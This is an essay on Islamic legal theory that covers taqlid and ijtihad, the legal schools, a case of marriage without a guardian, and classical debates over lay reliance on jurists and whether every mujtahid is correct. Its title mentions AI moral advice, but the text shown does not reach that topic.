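# Taqlid and Ijtihad: When Islamic Law Lets Laypeople Follow an Expert, and What This Suggests About AI Moral Advice

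## The basic ideas: law, jurists, questioners and schools

In Islamic law, ijtihad is a qualified jurist's full effort to derive a ruling from the sources of the law, and taqlid is accepting another person's legal view without knowing the proof for it. Islamic law covers prayer, fasting and diet as well as contracts, marriage and crime, so every adult Muslim needs rulings, but very few can derive them. Muslim jurists have therefore argued for more than a thousand years about when a person who cannot derive rulings may or must follow someone who can.

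### God's law and the jurists' understanding of it

The argument depends on a distinction between sharia and fiqh. Sharia is God's law, which Muslims hold to be free of error. Fiqh, from an Arabic verb meaning "to understand", is the jurists' understanding of that law, and it is fallible. When a jurist tells a questioner that a certain sale is forbidden, he is stating fiqh and may be wrong.

Sunni jurists, who belong to the larger of Islam's two main branches, generally recognise four sources of law. The first is the Qur'an. The second is the example of the Prophet Muhammad, known through hadith, which are reports of what he said and did. Each report has a chain of transmitters, whose reliability specialists grade. The third is consensus, the unanimous agreement of the qualified jurists of any one era after the Prophet's death. The fourth is analogy, which extends a ruling from a case that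 the texts settle to one that they do not mention. *The Waraqat of Imam al-Haramayn al-Juwayni* (Musharraf 2015), a commentary on an eleventh-century beginner's manual, illustrates analogy with nabidh, a drink of dates or raisins that can ferment. The texts forbid wine. The jurist concludes that wine is forbidden because it intoxicates, finds that fermented nabidh also intoxicates, and extends the prohibition to it. He may identify the wrong cause, since the texts do not always state it. Twelver Shi'i jurists reject this kind of analogy and name reason as the fourth source.

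Legal theory (usul al-fiqh, "the roots of fiqh") sets out the sources and who may interpret them. It also grades proofs as decisive, which leave no room for disagreement, or probable, which make a ruling only likely. Ijtihad applies where the proof is probable. Al-Juwayni, the Shafi'i jurist who wrote the manual, ranks proofs that give certainty above those that give probability, and textual statements above analogies.

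### Who asks and who answers

A jurist qualified to perform ijtihad is a mujtahid. According to the historian Wael Hallaq's *Was the Gate of Ijtihad Closed?* (1984, online 2009), classical jurists meant an effort that continues until the jurist's faculties can do no more. In al-Ghazali's comparison, as retold in *The Truth About Taqlid (Part I)* (Sharif, 2007), a defence of taqlid, rulings are the fruit of a tree, the texts are its trunk and branches, and the mujtahid is the man who knows how to make it bear fruit. The training covers Arabic, the legal verses and reports, earlier points of consensus and legal theory. The World Federation, a Twelver Shi'i body, reports a jurist's remark that digging a well with a needle would be easier.

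Everyone else, including a surgeon or a professor of Arabic poetry, is a layperson with respect to the ruling. A person who practises taqlid is a muqallid. Sharif counts even students who have worked through their school's textbooks as muqallids. He quotes the Damascus jurist Ibn Taymiyya (1263–1328), who reasoned that someone who knows one scholar's view and its proof, but not the rival scholar's, cannot weigh the two. Full knowledge of a proof means knowing the text, how the ruling arises from it and how to resolve a conflict with other texts.

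A mufti is a jurist who answers legal questions put to him, and his answer is a fatwa. A judge (qadi) decides disputes. The same man may do both jobs, but a fatwa and a judgment differ in force because they are reached differently. A mufti usually hears one person and states the law on the assumption that the facts are as the questioner describes them. He summons nobody, examines no witnesses and has no officers to enforce his answer, so whether the questioner acts on it is a matter of conscience. A judge is appointed by the ruler, hears both sides, weighs the testimony and gives an order.

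His order also has to end the dispute, which it couldn't do if the losing party could reject it by citing a jurist who disagreed. Jurists therefore generally held that a verdict on a debatable question binds both parties, even a party whose own school teaches the opposite. A fatwa does not bind anyone who prefers another mufti's view. Al-Qarafi, a jurist in thirteenth-century Cairo, wrote a book on this distinction between verdicts and fatwas. Mohammad Fadel translated the book into English in 2017.

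### The schools

A school (madhhab) is a tradition of legal doctrine named after a founding jurist, though later generations developed most of the doctrine. Several early schools died out. The four that survive in Sunni Islam accept one another as legitimate. This matters for taqlid because when two schools give a Muslim opposite answers, neither treats the other's answer as heresy.

The Hanafi school began with Abu Hanifa (699–767), who taught in Kufa in Iraq. His pupils Abu Yusuf and al-Shaybani shaped much of its doctrine and often disagreed with him, so finding "the Hanafi view" can mean choosing among three men's opinions. Critics called the early Iraqi jurists "people of opinion" because they reasoned so freely. The Ottoman Empire codified Hanafi law in the 1870s, and the school is the main one today in Turkey and in Central and South Asia.

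Malik ibn Anas (711–795) worked in Medina, the city the Prophet had governed. He reasoned that the settled practice of its people preserved the Prophet's example, and he could prefer that practice to a report resting on a single line of transmitters. His *Muwatta* is among the oldest surviving books of Islamic law. The Maliki school prevails in North and West Africa.

Al-Shafi'i (767–820) studied under Malik but later broke with this reliance on local custom. In his *Risala* he argued that a sound report from the Prophet outranks the practice of any city, and he ranked Qur'an, Prophetic example, consensus and analogy in an order that later Sunni theorists largely adopted. Al-Juwayni and al-Ghazali belonged to the Shafi'i school, which is strongest in East Africa and Southeast Asia.

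Ahmad ibn Hanbal (780–855), of Baghdad, was primarily a collector of hadith, though also a jurist. He used analogy only as a last resort, preferring even reports of doubtful reliability. He objected to people writing down his rulings, but his followers did so anyway. The Hanbali school is the smallest of the four and is centred in Arabia. Ibn Taymiyya and his pupil Ibn al-Qayyim belonged to it, and modern critics of taqlid quote both men very often, as do some of its defenders.

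Twelver Shi'ism is the largest branch of Shi'i Islam. Its followers believe that authority passed from the Prophet to a line of twelve Imams from his family, whom God protected from error. Its legal school, the Ja'fari, is named after the sixth Imam, Ja'far al-Sadiq (702–765). Twelvers believe that the twelfth Imam is alive but hidden. No deputy has spoken for him since 941, so interpretation was left to fallible jurists. A Twelver layperson today follows the rulings of a living jurist, called a marja' al-taqlid. According to *Ijtihad and Taqlid according to the Shi‘ah*, this rule about living authorities has made the words "ijtihad" and "taqlid" more common among the Shi'a than among other Muslims.

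### What taqlid means, and to whom

The Arabic verb behind "taqlid" means to put a collar or necklace around a neck. The collar can suggest an animal being led, or a sultan hanging a duty around an official's neck, so that the wearer bears the responsibility. Critics of taqlid favour the first image. Nadwi, in *Taqlīd (Blind Following)*, likens the muqallid to a camel that follows its master without asking where they are going, and he thinks such behaviour is beneath a creature to whom God gave intellect.

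Al-Ghazali defines taqlid as "accepting the view of someone without a proof", which Sharif counts among the most widely accepted definitions. It does not specify what must be proved. A layperson who follows a mufti has no proof of the ruling, but may well have a proof that following muftis is allowed, because the Qur'an (16:43) tells those who do not know to ask those who do. *The Theology of as-Sanūsī*, a study of a fifteenth-century North African theologian, shows him working through this ambiguity. If taqlid means acting on another's opinion without any reason, then consulting a mufti is not taqlid, since the verse supplies a reason. As-Sanusi also reports a rival definition from the jurist Ibn 'Arafa, who defines taqlid as firm belief in the opinion of someone who is not infallible, so that consulting a mufti does count as taqlid.

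The same definition of taqlid can lead to opposite conclusions. In his manual, al-Juwayni lists "without proof" as one definition and infers that accepting the Prophet's word would then be taqlid. As-Sanusi uses nearly the same words but infers the reverse, reasoning that the believer already has proof of the Prophet's truthfulness. Musharraf notes that al-Juwayni himself took this side in a larger work, holding that the Prophet's word is a proof and so following it cannot be taqlid.

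The dispute over taqlid is therefore partly about what the word means. Nadwi condemns followers who never question anything. Sharif defends, and for most Muslims requires, asking a scholar whose learning one has reason to trust for a ruling and acting on it, which is compatible with Nadwi's view. But they still leave a real disagreement about evidence. Many critics want laypeople to practise ittiba', by which they mean following a scholar's view after being shown the evidence for it. Sharif doubts that this changes much, since someone who sees one text and cannot test it against the others still depends on the scholar. Jurists mostly use "taqlid" in the broad sense of accepting a view without knowing its proof, which leaves open whether the acceptance is justified.

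### What most jurists kept outside taqlid

Even defenders of taqlid limited it. Al-Khatib al-Baghdadi, an eleventh-century scholar whom Sharif quotes, divided the rules of Islam into two kinds. Some are so plainly part of the religion that every Muslim must know them: the five daily prayers, the alms tax, the pilgrimage, and the bans on adultery and intoxicants. Taqlid is not allowed for these. The other rules, such as the details of worship and of commercial dealings, come from juristic inference, and a layperson may follow a scholar on them. For example, a layperson may ask a jurist whether a particular lapse spoils the prayer.

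Most jurists also excluded the core beliefs that God exists and is one, and that Muhammad is his prophet. One reason is that a mufti's authority comes from revelation, so his word cannot support belief in revelation. As-Sanusi argued that even a prophet's word cannot establish that God exists, because a person must already know God before a miracle can show that the prophet is reliable.

Theologians disagreed sharply over how strictly to apply this to ordinary believers. According to as-Sanusi, al-Qarafi held that even a person who tried his utmost and failed to understand the fundamentals was an unbeliever. In his own early works, as-Sanusi denied that someone who holds the creed by taqlid is a believer at all, but in a later work he wrote that most sound theologians accept such faith if the person holds it firmly. Al-Ghazali's position is harder to determine. Alhayyani (2024), in *Al-Ghazali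 on Taqlid, Ijtihad, and Forming Beliefs*, cites the historian Frank Griffel for the view that al-Ghazali welcomed taqlid among ordinary people because he feared that independent thinking would cost them their faith. But Alhayyani also finds that al-Ghazali asked even humble believers to grasp a basic argument for God's existence. Al-Ghazali had noticed in his youth that the children of Christians, Jews and Muslims grew up in their parents' religion, so a belief held by taqlid is only as reliable as the authority a person happens to be born near.

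### A marriage without a guardian

Suppose an adult woman marries a man she has chosen, before two witnesses and with an agreed dower, but without her guardian (wali). The guardian is normally her father or, if he is unavailable, her grandfather or another male relative on her father's side. If none of them is available, a magistrate takes the role. The mosque Masjid DarusSalam (2020) explains that the guardian's task is to look after her interests and see that the groom is a compatible match. She now asks a mufti whether she is married.

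In *Can a Shafi‘i Woman Marry Without Her Guardian?*, Sedick answers a Hanafi man who had married a twenty-year-old Shafi'i woman in Indonesia after her father cut off all contact. Sedick replies that the marriage is valid under Hanafi law if the man is a suitable match, but invalid under Shafi'i law. IslamQA's *Is a Marriage without a Wali Valid?* quotes the thirteenth-century Shafi'i authority al-Nawawi, who held that a woman cannot conclude her own marriage even with her guardian's permission. Most jurists agree with the Shafi'is that a guardian is required.

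The woman can settle part of this without help. She knows her age, whether she consented, who was in the room and whether her father could have come. She also knows, as every Muslim does, that sexual relations outside marriage are forbidden. She can find out that the schools disagree, and she can read in translation the report that a woman's marriage without her guardian's permission is invalid, which Shleibak (2010) cites against her in the fatwa *Is it true that according to the hanafi madhab...*. The questioner in Rabbani's *‘No marriage without a guardian’ and the Hanafi position* knew this much and asked how the Hanafis could hold their view despite such a report.

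She cannot answer that herself, however clever she is. Islamweb, a fatwa site that takes the majority view, cites Qur'an 2:221, which forbids believers to marry their women to polytheists and so seems to treat giving in marriage as the guardian's act. Hanafis point to 2:230, where the woman is the subject of the verb "marry". The two Arabic verbs share a root but differ in form, which English translations easily hide. Abu Hanifa also argued by analogy with a woman's undisputed right to buy and sell. In al-Juwayni's ranking, a textual statement outranks an analogy, so this argument helps her only if the report is unsound or covers fewer women than it appears to. To find out, she would have to assess the reliability of its transmitters, determine its scope and know every other relevant text.

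The Hanafi answer is not entirely fixed either. According to Sedick, the marriage is valid only if the groom is a suitable match. Masjid DarusSalam says the school's relied-upon view is that the marriage is valid whether or not he is, and attributes the stricter view to a different report of Abu Hanifa's opinion. Abu Yusuf held three opinions in turn, the first being that every such marriage is invalid.

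If the woman is a Shafi'i, her own school's position does not necessarily settle the question. A Shafi'i mufti on IslamQA was asked whether a Shafi'i may marry without a guardian by taqlid of Abu Hanifa. The mufti said yes, and added that the permission does not depend on need or hardship.

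## The seventh to eleventh centuries: may a layperson follow a scholar at all?

From the first generation onwards, Muslims took legal questions to people who knew more than they did. After the Prophet's death in 632, they went to his Companions, the Muslims who had known him personally. Al 'Alwani is a critic of taqlid, but in *Taqlid and Ijtihad* he accepts that ordinary people asked a Companion about their own case, acted on the reply, and might take the next question to someone else. He also cites the Prophet's reported remark that the only cure for ignorance is to ask. In the longer version of that report, some travellers had told a man with a head wound that he must still wash his whole body before praying. He washed and died, and the Prophet blamed the travellers for answering when they did not know.

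Still, some Companions distrusted the habit of following others. Ibn Mas'ud warned people against saying they would follow the crowd even if it went astray. The founders of the schools reportedly gave similar warnings about themselves. Malik said that he was human and might be wrong, so people should check his opinions against the Qur'an and the Prophet's example. Al-Shafi'i compared a person who seeks knowledge without proof to someone who gathers firewood at night and picks up a snake. Ahmad ibn Hanbal told the hadith scholar Abu Dawud not to imitate him or Malik, but to draw on the sources they had used.

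The evidence for these sayings is uneven. Al 'Alwani takes Ahmad's words from Abu Dawud's own record of his questions, but he takes Malik's from al-Shawkani, a Yemeni opponent of taqlid who died in 1834, more than a thousand years after Malik. Some of the sayings also seem to be meant for scholars. Abu Dawud, who heard Ahmad's warning, had spent his life studying the sources and could consult them himself. Abu Yusuf is reported to have warned that nobody may give his circle's opinions without knowing the reasons for them, which sounds like advice to colleagues and students. It offers little guidance to a layperson who wants to know whether his prayer was valid.

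Al-Muzani (d. 878), a pupil of al-Shafi'i, turned the warnings into an argument. He imagines asking a man who gives judgments by taqlid whether he has a proof. If he has one, he isn't practising taqlid, and if he doesn't, he is shedding blood and taking property without grounds. The man may answer that his teacher was a great scholar and must have had a proof. Al-Muzani replies that he should then prefer his teacher's teacher, and so on back to the Companions. Or the man may say that his teacher was better informed than earlier scholars, having added their knowledge to his own. But then the teacher's pupils are better informed still, and since the man is one of them, he ought to follow himself.

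In a letter translated in Yusuf's *Taqleed*, al-Ghazali later gave a reason for stopping partway along this chain. The Companions had scattered across many lands, and each had heard only some of the Prophet's words. Scholars two generations later travelled to collect the reports, so al-Shafi'i could have good grounds for differing from a Companion. The last step of al-Muzani's argument is also weak, because a pupil can inherit the collected reports without the skill to use them. In any case, al-Muzani is arguing against a man who gives judgments, and he leaves open what the people who come to that man should do.

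### The Baghdad Mu'tazilis: show the questioner the reason

The Mu'tazilis were theologians who gave reason a large role in establishing religious truth. Abu'l-Husayn al-Basri (d. 1044), a member of the Basran branch, reports in his *Mu'tamad* that some masters of the rival Baghdad branch forbade a layperson to accept a scholar's word, even on the details of the law, until the scholar had explained his proof. Al-Ghazali attributes a related view to "a group from among the Qadaris", a hostile name for the Mu'tazilis, who he says required laypeople either to look for the evidence themselves or to follow an infallible leader. Both men rejected the position they described. It may have had few living defenders by then, since the Baghdad branch had become largely irrelevant after 931, as Schmidtke writes in Adang, Fierro and Schmidtke's *Ibn Ḥazm of Cordoba* (2013).

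The argument rests on only two premises. A mufti can be mistaken, careless or dishonest, and a person who acts on the bare word of someone fallible in these ways has no assurance that the act is lawful. If the mufti explains his reasoning, the questioner doesn't have to rely on his word alone.

This requirement may not help much. Suppose the woman who married without her guardian asks a Hanafi mufti for his reason, and he points out that she is the subject of the verb "marry" in Qur'an 2:230. A Shafi'i can give her an equally clear reason for the opposite ruling, and she cannot weigh the two. Sharif's objection to showing laypeople the evidence applies here. The requirement still has some use, because a mufti who has to explain himself cannot easily hide that he has no reason, and the woman may notice that he has misunderstood the facts of her case.

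### Ibn Hazm: ask where the answer comes from

Ibn Hazm (994–1064) of Cordoba went further and rejected taqlid for everyone, scholars included. According to Abdallah, in *Notes on Ibn Hazm's Rejection of Analogy (Qiyas)*, he devoted himself fully to law and theology after his political career failed. The Maliki school, which Cordoba's Umayyad rulers had supported, dominated Muslim Spain. Fierro (2018) recounts in *Why Ibn Ḥazm became a Ẓāhirī* that Ibn Hazm instead chose the Zahiri school, which kept to the apparent meaning of the texts, rejected analogy, and has since died out.

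Ibn Hazm's case against taqlid follows from his view of the law. He held that God completed the religion in the Prophet's lifetime, so the law consists of what God and the Prophet laid down, and whatever they left unmentioned is permitted. A Muslim owes obedience to nobody else. Anyone who adopts a rule because Malik or Abu Hanifa held it is therefore treating a fallible man as a lawgiver. In *al-Muhalla*, his large work on law, Ibn Hazm forbids taqlid of anyone, living or dead, and requires each person to do as much ijtihad as he can.

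For a layperson, that is very little. He should find out who in his area knows most about the religion the Prophet brought and ask that person his question. He should then ask whether the answer is what God and His Messenger commanded. If the mufti says yes, he acts on it. If the mufti says it is his own opinion, an analogy, or the view of some earlier jurist, or if he falls silent or scolds the questioner, the layperson must ask someone else.

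An illiterate person can ask this question, and it screens out answers that even the mufti doesn't trace to revelation. But it can't show whether a yes is mistaken. The Hanafi who relies on 2:230 and the Shafi'i who relies on the report about guardians can both say yes in good faith, so the woman still doesn't know which of them to follow. The question would change the outcome only if the Hanafi admitted that he was reasoning by analogy from her right to buy and sell. She would then have to leave him, although most Sunni jurists accept analogy as a source of law. Much of Ibn Hazm's quarrel with the other schools is therefore about which answers count as law. He is closer to them on the layperson's dependence than his language suggests, because his layperson also takes a scholar's word for what the texts contain.

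### The case for following

Defenders of lay taqlid cite Qur'an 16:43, which commands people to ask those who know. In context, God says that the messengers before Muhammad were also men, and tells doubters to ask the people who have the earlier scriptures. Jurists read the wording as a general rule, but the verse does not specify whether the answer must come with its evidence. A Baghdad Mu'tazili could obey it by asking for both the answer and the evidence. Ibn Hazm could also obey it, since he understood it as telling people to ask scholars what had been revealed, not what they thought.

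Al-Ghazali relies more on the practice of the Companions. His fullest treatment is in *al-Mustasfa*, a book on legal theory he finished a few years before his death in 1111. Ebrahim Moosa translates the relevant chapter in Arabi, Powers and Spectorsky's *Islamic Legal Thought* (2013). Al-Ghazali argues that the Companions answered laypeople's questions and never told them to become mujtahids first. He imagines a Shi'i objecting that the people should have followed 'Ali, the first Imam, who was infallible but hid his position for fear of civil strife. Al-Ghazali replies that on this theory nobody could trust anything 'Ali said, since he might have said any of it out of fear.

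This is good evidence against demanding legal training from everyone, but weaker evidence that people accepted rulings without reasons, because a Companion who answered "I saw the Prophet do it this way" was giving the ruling and its evidence together. Al 'Alwani writes that most scholars required the questioner to ask for the proof and the scholar to supply it. That is hard to reconcile with al-Ghazali's account, or with a passage from Ibn Taymiyya that al 'Alwani himself quotes. Ibn Taymiyya reports that most scholars allow taqlid to anyone incapable of ijtihad, and compares such a person to someone who cannot find water for ablutions and so uses the permitted substitute.

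Al-Ghazali's other argument is about work. Set out in steps, it runs:

1. God's law binds laypeople as well as scholars.
2. If every layperson had to become a mujtahid, farming and the trades would stop and people would have no children. The scholars, with nobody to feed them, would have to earn their own living, so learning would disappear as well.
3. God cannot have required something that would ruin the world.
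4. Laypeople must therefore be able to meet their obligations by asking scholars.

The second step is plausible, given how long the training takes. But the premises show only that not everyone can be trained, and the Baghdad masters, as al-Basri reports them, asked for less than that. A farmer can listen to a mufti's reason for one ruling without losing his harvest. To defeat their view, al-Ghazali needs the further premise that a reason is of little use to someone who cannot weigh it against the rest of the evidence, since learning to do that would require the full training. With that premise, the argument is strong. It does not apply to Ibn Hazm's view, because anyone can ask the question he requires without training or giving up work.

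### A proof for following, but not for the ruling

Al-Ghazali anticipates the complaint that he has refuted taqlid and then recommended it. Earlier in the chapter he attacks people who make taqlid a duty, among them the Isma'ilis, a Shi'i branch who taught that truth comes only from an infallible guide. He asks how they know that their authority cannot err. They cannot say that it is self-evident, and they have forbidden inquiry. If they trust him because he calls himself truthful, or because another authority vouches for him, they still have to explain why they believe that claim or that other authority. He also asks how their conviction differs from that of a Jew or a Christian.

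They suggested following the majority. He answered that the truth may be so obscure that only a few can grasp it, and that the Prophet himself had begun with very few followers. When they worried that inquiry breeds doubt, he compared them to a man who starves himself for fear of choking.

Al-Ghazali argues that these objections do not apply to a layperson who consults a mufti. Taqlid, he says, means accepting a statement without proof, and the layperson has a proof in the consensus of the Companions that laypeople must follow muftis. He compares the layperson to a judge, who has proof that the law requires him to accept the testimony of upright witnesses, though he has no proof that they are telling the truth.

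Given al-Ghazali's proof, the woman in the marriage case can say that she acted on a mufti's fatwa because God's law directs people like her to do so. Al-Ghazali considers this certain. But she still can't explain why her marriage is valid, except by saying that the mufti told her so. She knows no more about the ruling itself than any other muqallid, and al-Ghazali grants that the mufti may be mistaken or even deceitful.

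The proof gives the layperson an excuse. Al-Ghazali writes that a father who treats his gravely ill child by guesswork is liable for the result, whereas one who consulted a physician was not negligent, even if the child dies. Consulting a physician improves the child's odds only if the father picks a competent one, so al-Ghazali requires the layperson to ask only someone known for learning and integrity.

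### Can a layperson check the consensus?

His proof rests on consensus, which is hard for someone who isn't a jurist to verify. Hallaq (1997), in *A History of Islamic Legal Theories*, writes that people recognise a consensus only in retrospect, and that it makes a ruling as certain as a verse of the Qur'an. The woman would need to know that the Companions agreed and that their agreement binds her. If she knows this because a mufti told her, she is following muftis on a mufti's word, which is the same kind of circular reasoning that al-Ghazali had criticised in the Isma'ilis.

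His partial answer is that the Companions' practice is known through recurrent testimony, meaning reports from so many people that nobody can reasonably doubt them. People who have never been to Mecca know in the same way that it exists, without needing a jurist to tell them. Ibn Hazm could not easily dismiss the appeal either, because the Companions' consensus was the only kind he accepted. He would have to say that they agreed on passing down the Prophet's words, not on giving their own opinions.

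But recurrent testimony shows only that many people asked and received answers. It is much harder to establish that no Companion objected. The principle that a consensus cannot be wrong also rests on verses and reports whose meaning jurists have to argue for. A layperson who appeals to consensus is therefore relying on jurists again, and her argument is circular if she has no other reason to follow them.

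A layperson can see without a scholar's help that the law binds her, that she cannot derive it, and that her town would go hungry if everybody tried. This gives her a sound practical reason to ask a scholar, but not the certainty that al-Ghazali claims for the rule. It also does not settle whether she should ask for the scholar's reasons.

### Why creed was different

This practical reason is much weaker for belief in God's existence or Muhammad's prophethood, which helps explain why many theologians demanded more than taqlid there. Deriving the law of sale takes years, but a simple argument for a creator takes a minute. Yusuf quotes a Bedouin woman who argued that, just as camel dung shows that there is a camel about, the dark night and the high sky must show that there is a God who knows all. The comparison with the judge also fails, because his permission to act on probable testimony comes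 from revelation, and a person who does not yet accept revelation cannot rely on that permission.

Scripture supported the same conclusion. Ibn al-'Arabi, a Maliki jurist from Spain who had studied with al-Ghazali, raised the difficulty in the question that prompted al-Ghazali's letter. Qur'an 43:22 condemns idolaters who say that they found their fathers following a religion and are following in their steps. According to a well-known report, two angels question the dead in their graves, and the hypocrite can only reply that he heard people saying something and said it too. Ibn al-'Arabi asked how ordinary Muslims who hold their creed without knowing the proofs differ from these people.

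Al-Ghazali replied that the Qur'an condemns following others against the evidence, as the idolaters did when they worshipped objects that could neither hear nor understand. He held that a person who reaches the truth by following someone has done enough, and that only some members of the community need to know the proofs. This seems milder than *al-Mustasfa*, where he denies that taqlid leads to knowledge in any field, but the two positions are compatible if God requires ordinary people to have true belief and not knowledge. However, a believer cannot tell from his own conviction whether he has followed others to the truth or into error. Al-Ghazali had asked the Isma'ilis how their conviction differed from a Christian's, and a Muslim who believes only because his parents did could not answer that question any better than they could.

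Yusuf, who defends taqlid, thinks such people are rare. He writes that even a street cleaner could explain, if awkwardly, that he believes in hell because the Qur'an mentions it and he has some simple reason for thinking the Qur'an is from God.

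## The eighth to twelfth centuries: is every qualified jurist correct?

Al-Ghazali granted that a mufti may be mistaken, but jurists disagreed about what that could mean. Suppose two mujtahids, one Hanafi and one Shafi'i, examine the marriage without a guardian. Each studies the texts as thoroughly as he can. The Hanafi concludes that the woman is married, and the Shafi'i concludes that she is not. Rahman's *Imām al-Shāṭibī’s Views on Divergences in Juristic Opinions, the Correct View* says that al-Shatibi, a Maliki jurist in fourteenth-century Spain, reported a consensus that a mujtahid may not abandon his own opinion for a colleague's. God's law therefore seems to require one man to affirm the marriage and the other to deny it. Must one of them be wrong about that law?

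Jurists usually phrased this question as "is every mujtahid correct?" The phrase is ambiguous, as Ziad Bou Akl explains in Bouhafa's *Towards New Perspectives on Ethics in Islam* (2021). It can mean that every mujtahid acts correctly because he does what God asks of him, so nobody may blame him even if his answer is false. It can also mean that every mujtahid's answer is true, because God had not fixed an answer for him to find. This stronger claim is called infallibilism. Fallibilists hold that one answer is correct and that God excuses a mujtahid who did his best and missed it. They could also say that every mujtahid is correct, if they meant his conduct.

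This makes it hard to count supporters. Namazi (2009), in *Ijtihād*, writes that most Sunni scholars were infallibilists, but Rahman quotes a Hanafi commentator who attributes the opposite view to Sunnis in general. Even Abu Hanifa's own followers disagreed about his position. Namazi retells a story in which the twelfth-century jurist al-Kasani argued with a fellow Hanafi in Anatolia, who insisted that Abu Hanifa had thought every mujtahid correct. Al-Kasani lost patience and raised his whip to strike him.

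### One answer, and an excuse for missing it

Early evidence supports al-Kasani's view. Al-Shaybani (d. 805), Abu Hanifa's pupil, taught that when one jurist permits a thing and another forbids it, only one of them is correct before God, and he said that Abu Hanifa and Abu Yusuf agreed. His example, in the Arabic text that Rahman prints, is a disagreement over whether sexual relations with a particular woman are lawful. He held that the jurist who is wrong has still done his duty by exercising his judgment, and that God rewards him. Malik reportedly gave a similar answer when asked about the slogan, though Rahman takes this from al-Shatibi, who wrote some six centuries after Malik.

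Al-Shirazi (d. 1083), a Shafi'i who taught in Baghdad, argued that the same act cannot be both lawful and forbidden. He also thought that jurists would have no reason to debate if both sides were already right. Ibn Taymiyya later took the same side. He held that there is only one truth to find, though a mujtahid who does his best has obeyed God whether or not he finds it.

Twelver jurists had a further reason to be fallibilists. Their Imams taught that the Qur'an and the Prophet's example contain a ruling for everything people need. Al-Tusi (d. 1067) concluded that God has one ruling for each problem, and that a qualified jurist who misses it is blameless if he tried his utmost. Namazi cites the modern Twelver scholar Murtada Mutahhari, who traced infallibilism to the opposite assumption, that limited texts cannot cover an unlimited number of new cases, so God must have left scholars to fill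 the gaps. Mutahhari also pointed out that jurists change their minds, and he could not see how a jurist could be right both times.

### No answer until the jurist reaches one

The leading infallibilists were theologians, including several Mu'tazilis of Basra and al-Baqillani (d. 1013). Al-Baqillani belonged to the Ash'ari school, which denied that acts are good or bad apart from God's commands. Al-Ghazali, another Ash'ari, came to infallibilism gradually. In an early book he held, as his teacher al-Juwayni did, that every mujtahid acts correctly but that God knows one right answer. In *al-Mustasfa* he dropped the claim that there is one right answer.

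He gave up the idea of a single right answer only for questions open to ijtihad. He thought there was one truth on matters that a clear text settles, on the principles of legal theory and on theology that reason can prove, and that people who missed it deserved blame.

Al-Ghazali's argument starts from the premise that nothing is lawful or forbidden until God addresses people about it. Where God has spoken clearly, there is a ruling, but where He has left only signs, al-Ghazali denies that an unspoken ruling lies behind them. His standard example was the law of usury. The Prophet forbade people to exchange wheat, and certain other goods, for unequal amounts of the same good. To extend this ban by analogy, a jurist has to decide which feature of wheat matters. Abu Hanifa thought it was that people sell it by measure, while al-Shafi'i thought it was that they eat it. They therefore disagree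 about whether the ban covers gypsum, which merchants sell by measure but nobody eats. Al-Ghazali considers both right, because neither feature produces the ban by its own nature, and God can make one the sign for Abu Hanifa and the other the sign for al-Shafi'i.

This also answers al-Shirazi's complaint about contradiction. Carrion is forbidden to a well-fed Muslim and lawful to a starving one, and nobody thinks the law contradicts itself. If rulings apply to people in their circumstances, gypsum can also have two rulings. As for debate, Bou Akl notes that al-Ghazali saw it mainly as mental exercise and did not expect it to settle legal questions.

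Al-Ghazali says that the same signs convince one jurist and not another partly because jurists differ in temperament and training. He compares a jurist's inclination to finding a face beautiful. Abu Bakr, the first caliph, gave Muslims equal stipends because he cared little for worldly goods. His successor 'Umar gave more to people of greater merit, to encourage virtue. Al-Ghazali attributes the difference to their characters and thinks neither was wrong.

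A jurist still may not simply pick the answer he likes. He must go through all the evidence and follow the view he finds strongest, which then binds him. Al-Ghazali says that a mujtahid, like a judge who must accept upright witnesses, can be certain of his ruling even though the evidence for it is only probable. Zysow's *The Economy of Certainty* describes infallibilism as a radical way of regaining certainty in a legal system that admits probability.

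Al-Ghazali also argues from punishment. Either a mujtahid can reach the supposed right answer or he can't. If he can't, God would not require it of him. If he can, missing it is disobedience, and he should be punished. But all but a small minority agree that he should not be punished, so he had no duty to find it. Ibn Rushd (d. 1198), the Spanish jurist and philosopher known in Latin as Averroes, replied that a person can have a duty, fail in it and be forgiven. Even without that reply, al-Ghazali has shown at most that God does not oblige jurists to find the right answer. Al-Shaybani could agree with that, since he thought their duty was to exercise judgment. Al-Ghazali's further claim that there is no right answer depends on his account of what rulings are, and a Mu'tazili of the Baghdad branch, who thought that acts are good or bad in themselves, had no reason to accept that account.

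### What is the jurist looking for?

Infallibilists also had to explain what a mujtahid is searching for. He puts great effort into weighing texts, apparently to discover what God wants. But if God wants nothing in particular until the search is finished, it is hard to say what there was to discover.

Some Mu'tazilis answered with the doctrine of the "most fitting" ruling (*al-ashbah*). On this view, God has issued no ruling on the case, but there is one He would have issued if He had issued any. The mujtahid tries to find that ruling, and whether or not he finds it, the conclusion he reaches is God's ruling for him. This gives the jurist something to search for, but it brings the doctrine close to fallibilism, because two jurists who disagree can't both have found the most fitting answer. Al-Ghazali rejected it because he held that a ruling God might have issued but didn't is not a ruling.

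His view implied that jurists look for something that isn't there. Bou Akl suggests that he may have thought it a useful illusion for jurists to treat "lawful" and "forbidden" as properties of things while they work, with the theologian explaining afterwards that they are not. Al-Isfarayini, a fellow Ash'ari of an earlier generation, had said that the doctrine begins in sophistry and ends in heresy. Al-Ghazali quotes the remark without naming him and attributes it to a good-hearted jurist who knows no legal theory.

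The criticism seems to have had some effect. After copies of *al-Mustasfa* were in circulation, al-Ghazali added a chapter to clarify his position. In it he allows that some uncertain questions have a settled answer, such as what a speaker meant by his words or whether a known rule applies to a particular case, while others, such as which feature of wheat matters, do not. The book's modern editor al-Ashqar, himself a fallibilist, thinks that al-Ghazali takes back nine-tenths of the doctrine in this chapter.

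### Two rewards, tolerant Companions and a traveller

Both sides used the same evidence, a well-known report in which the Prophet promises two rewards to a judge who exerts himself and is correct, and one to a judge who exerts himself and is mistaken. Fallibilists find their whole doctrine in this report. They hold that judgments can be correct or mistaken, that a mistaken judge earns a reward for his effort, and that a correct judge earns a second for being right.

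Al-Ghazali replied that the report concerns judges, who can be mistaken about facts. A judge tries to return property to its owner. If the witnesses lie and he gives it to the wrong person, he fails in his aim, but he has done what God required by following credible testimony. Al-Ghazali also used the report against the fallibilists, asking how a judge could earn any reward for ruling against God's law. They have a simple answer, that God rewards the effort. Al-Ghazali's reading is possible, but it restricts the promised reward to errors of fact, and the report's wording contains no such limit. On balance the report favours the fallibilists. It does not prove their case, though, because al-Ghazali counted this dispute among the questions of legal theory that need decisive proof, and a report passed down through only a few transmitters establishes only probability.

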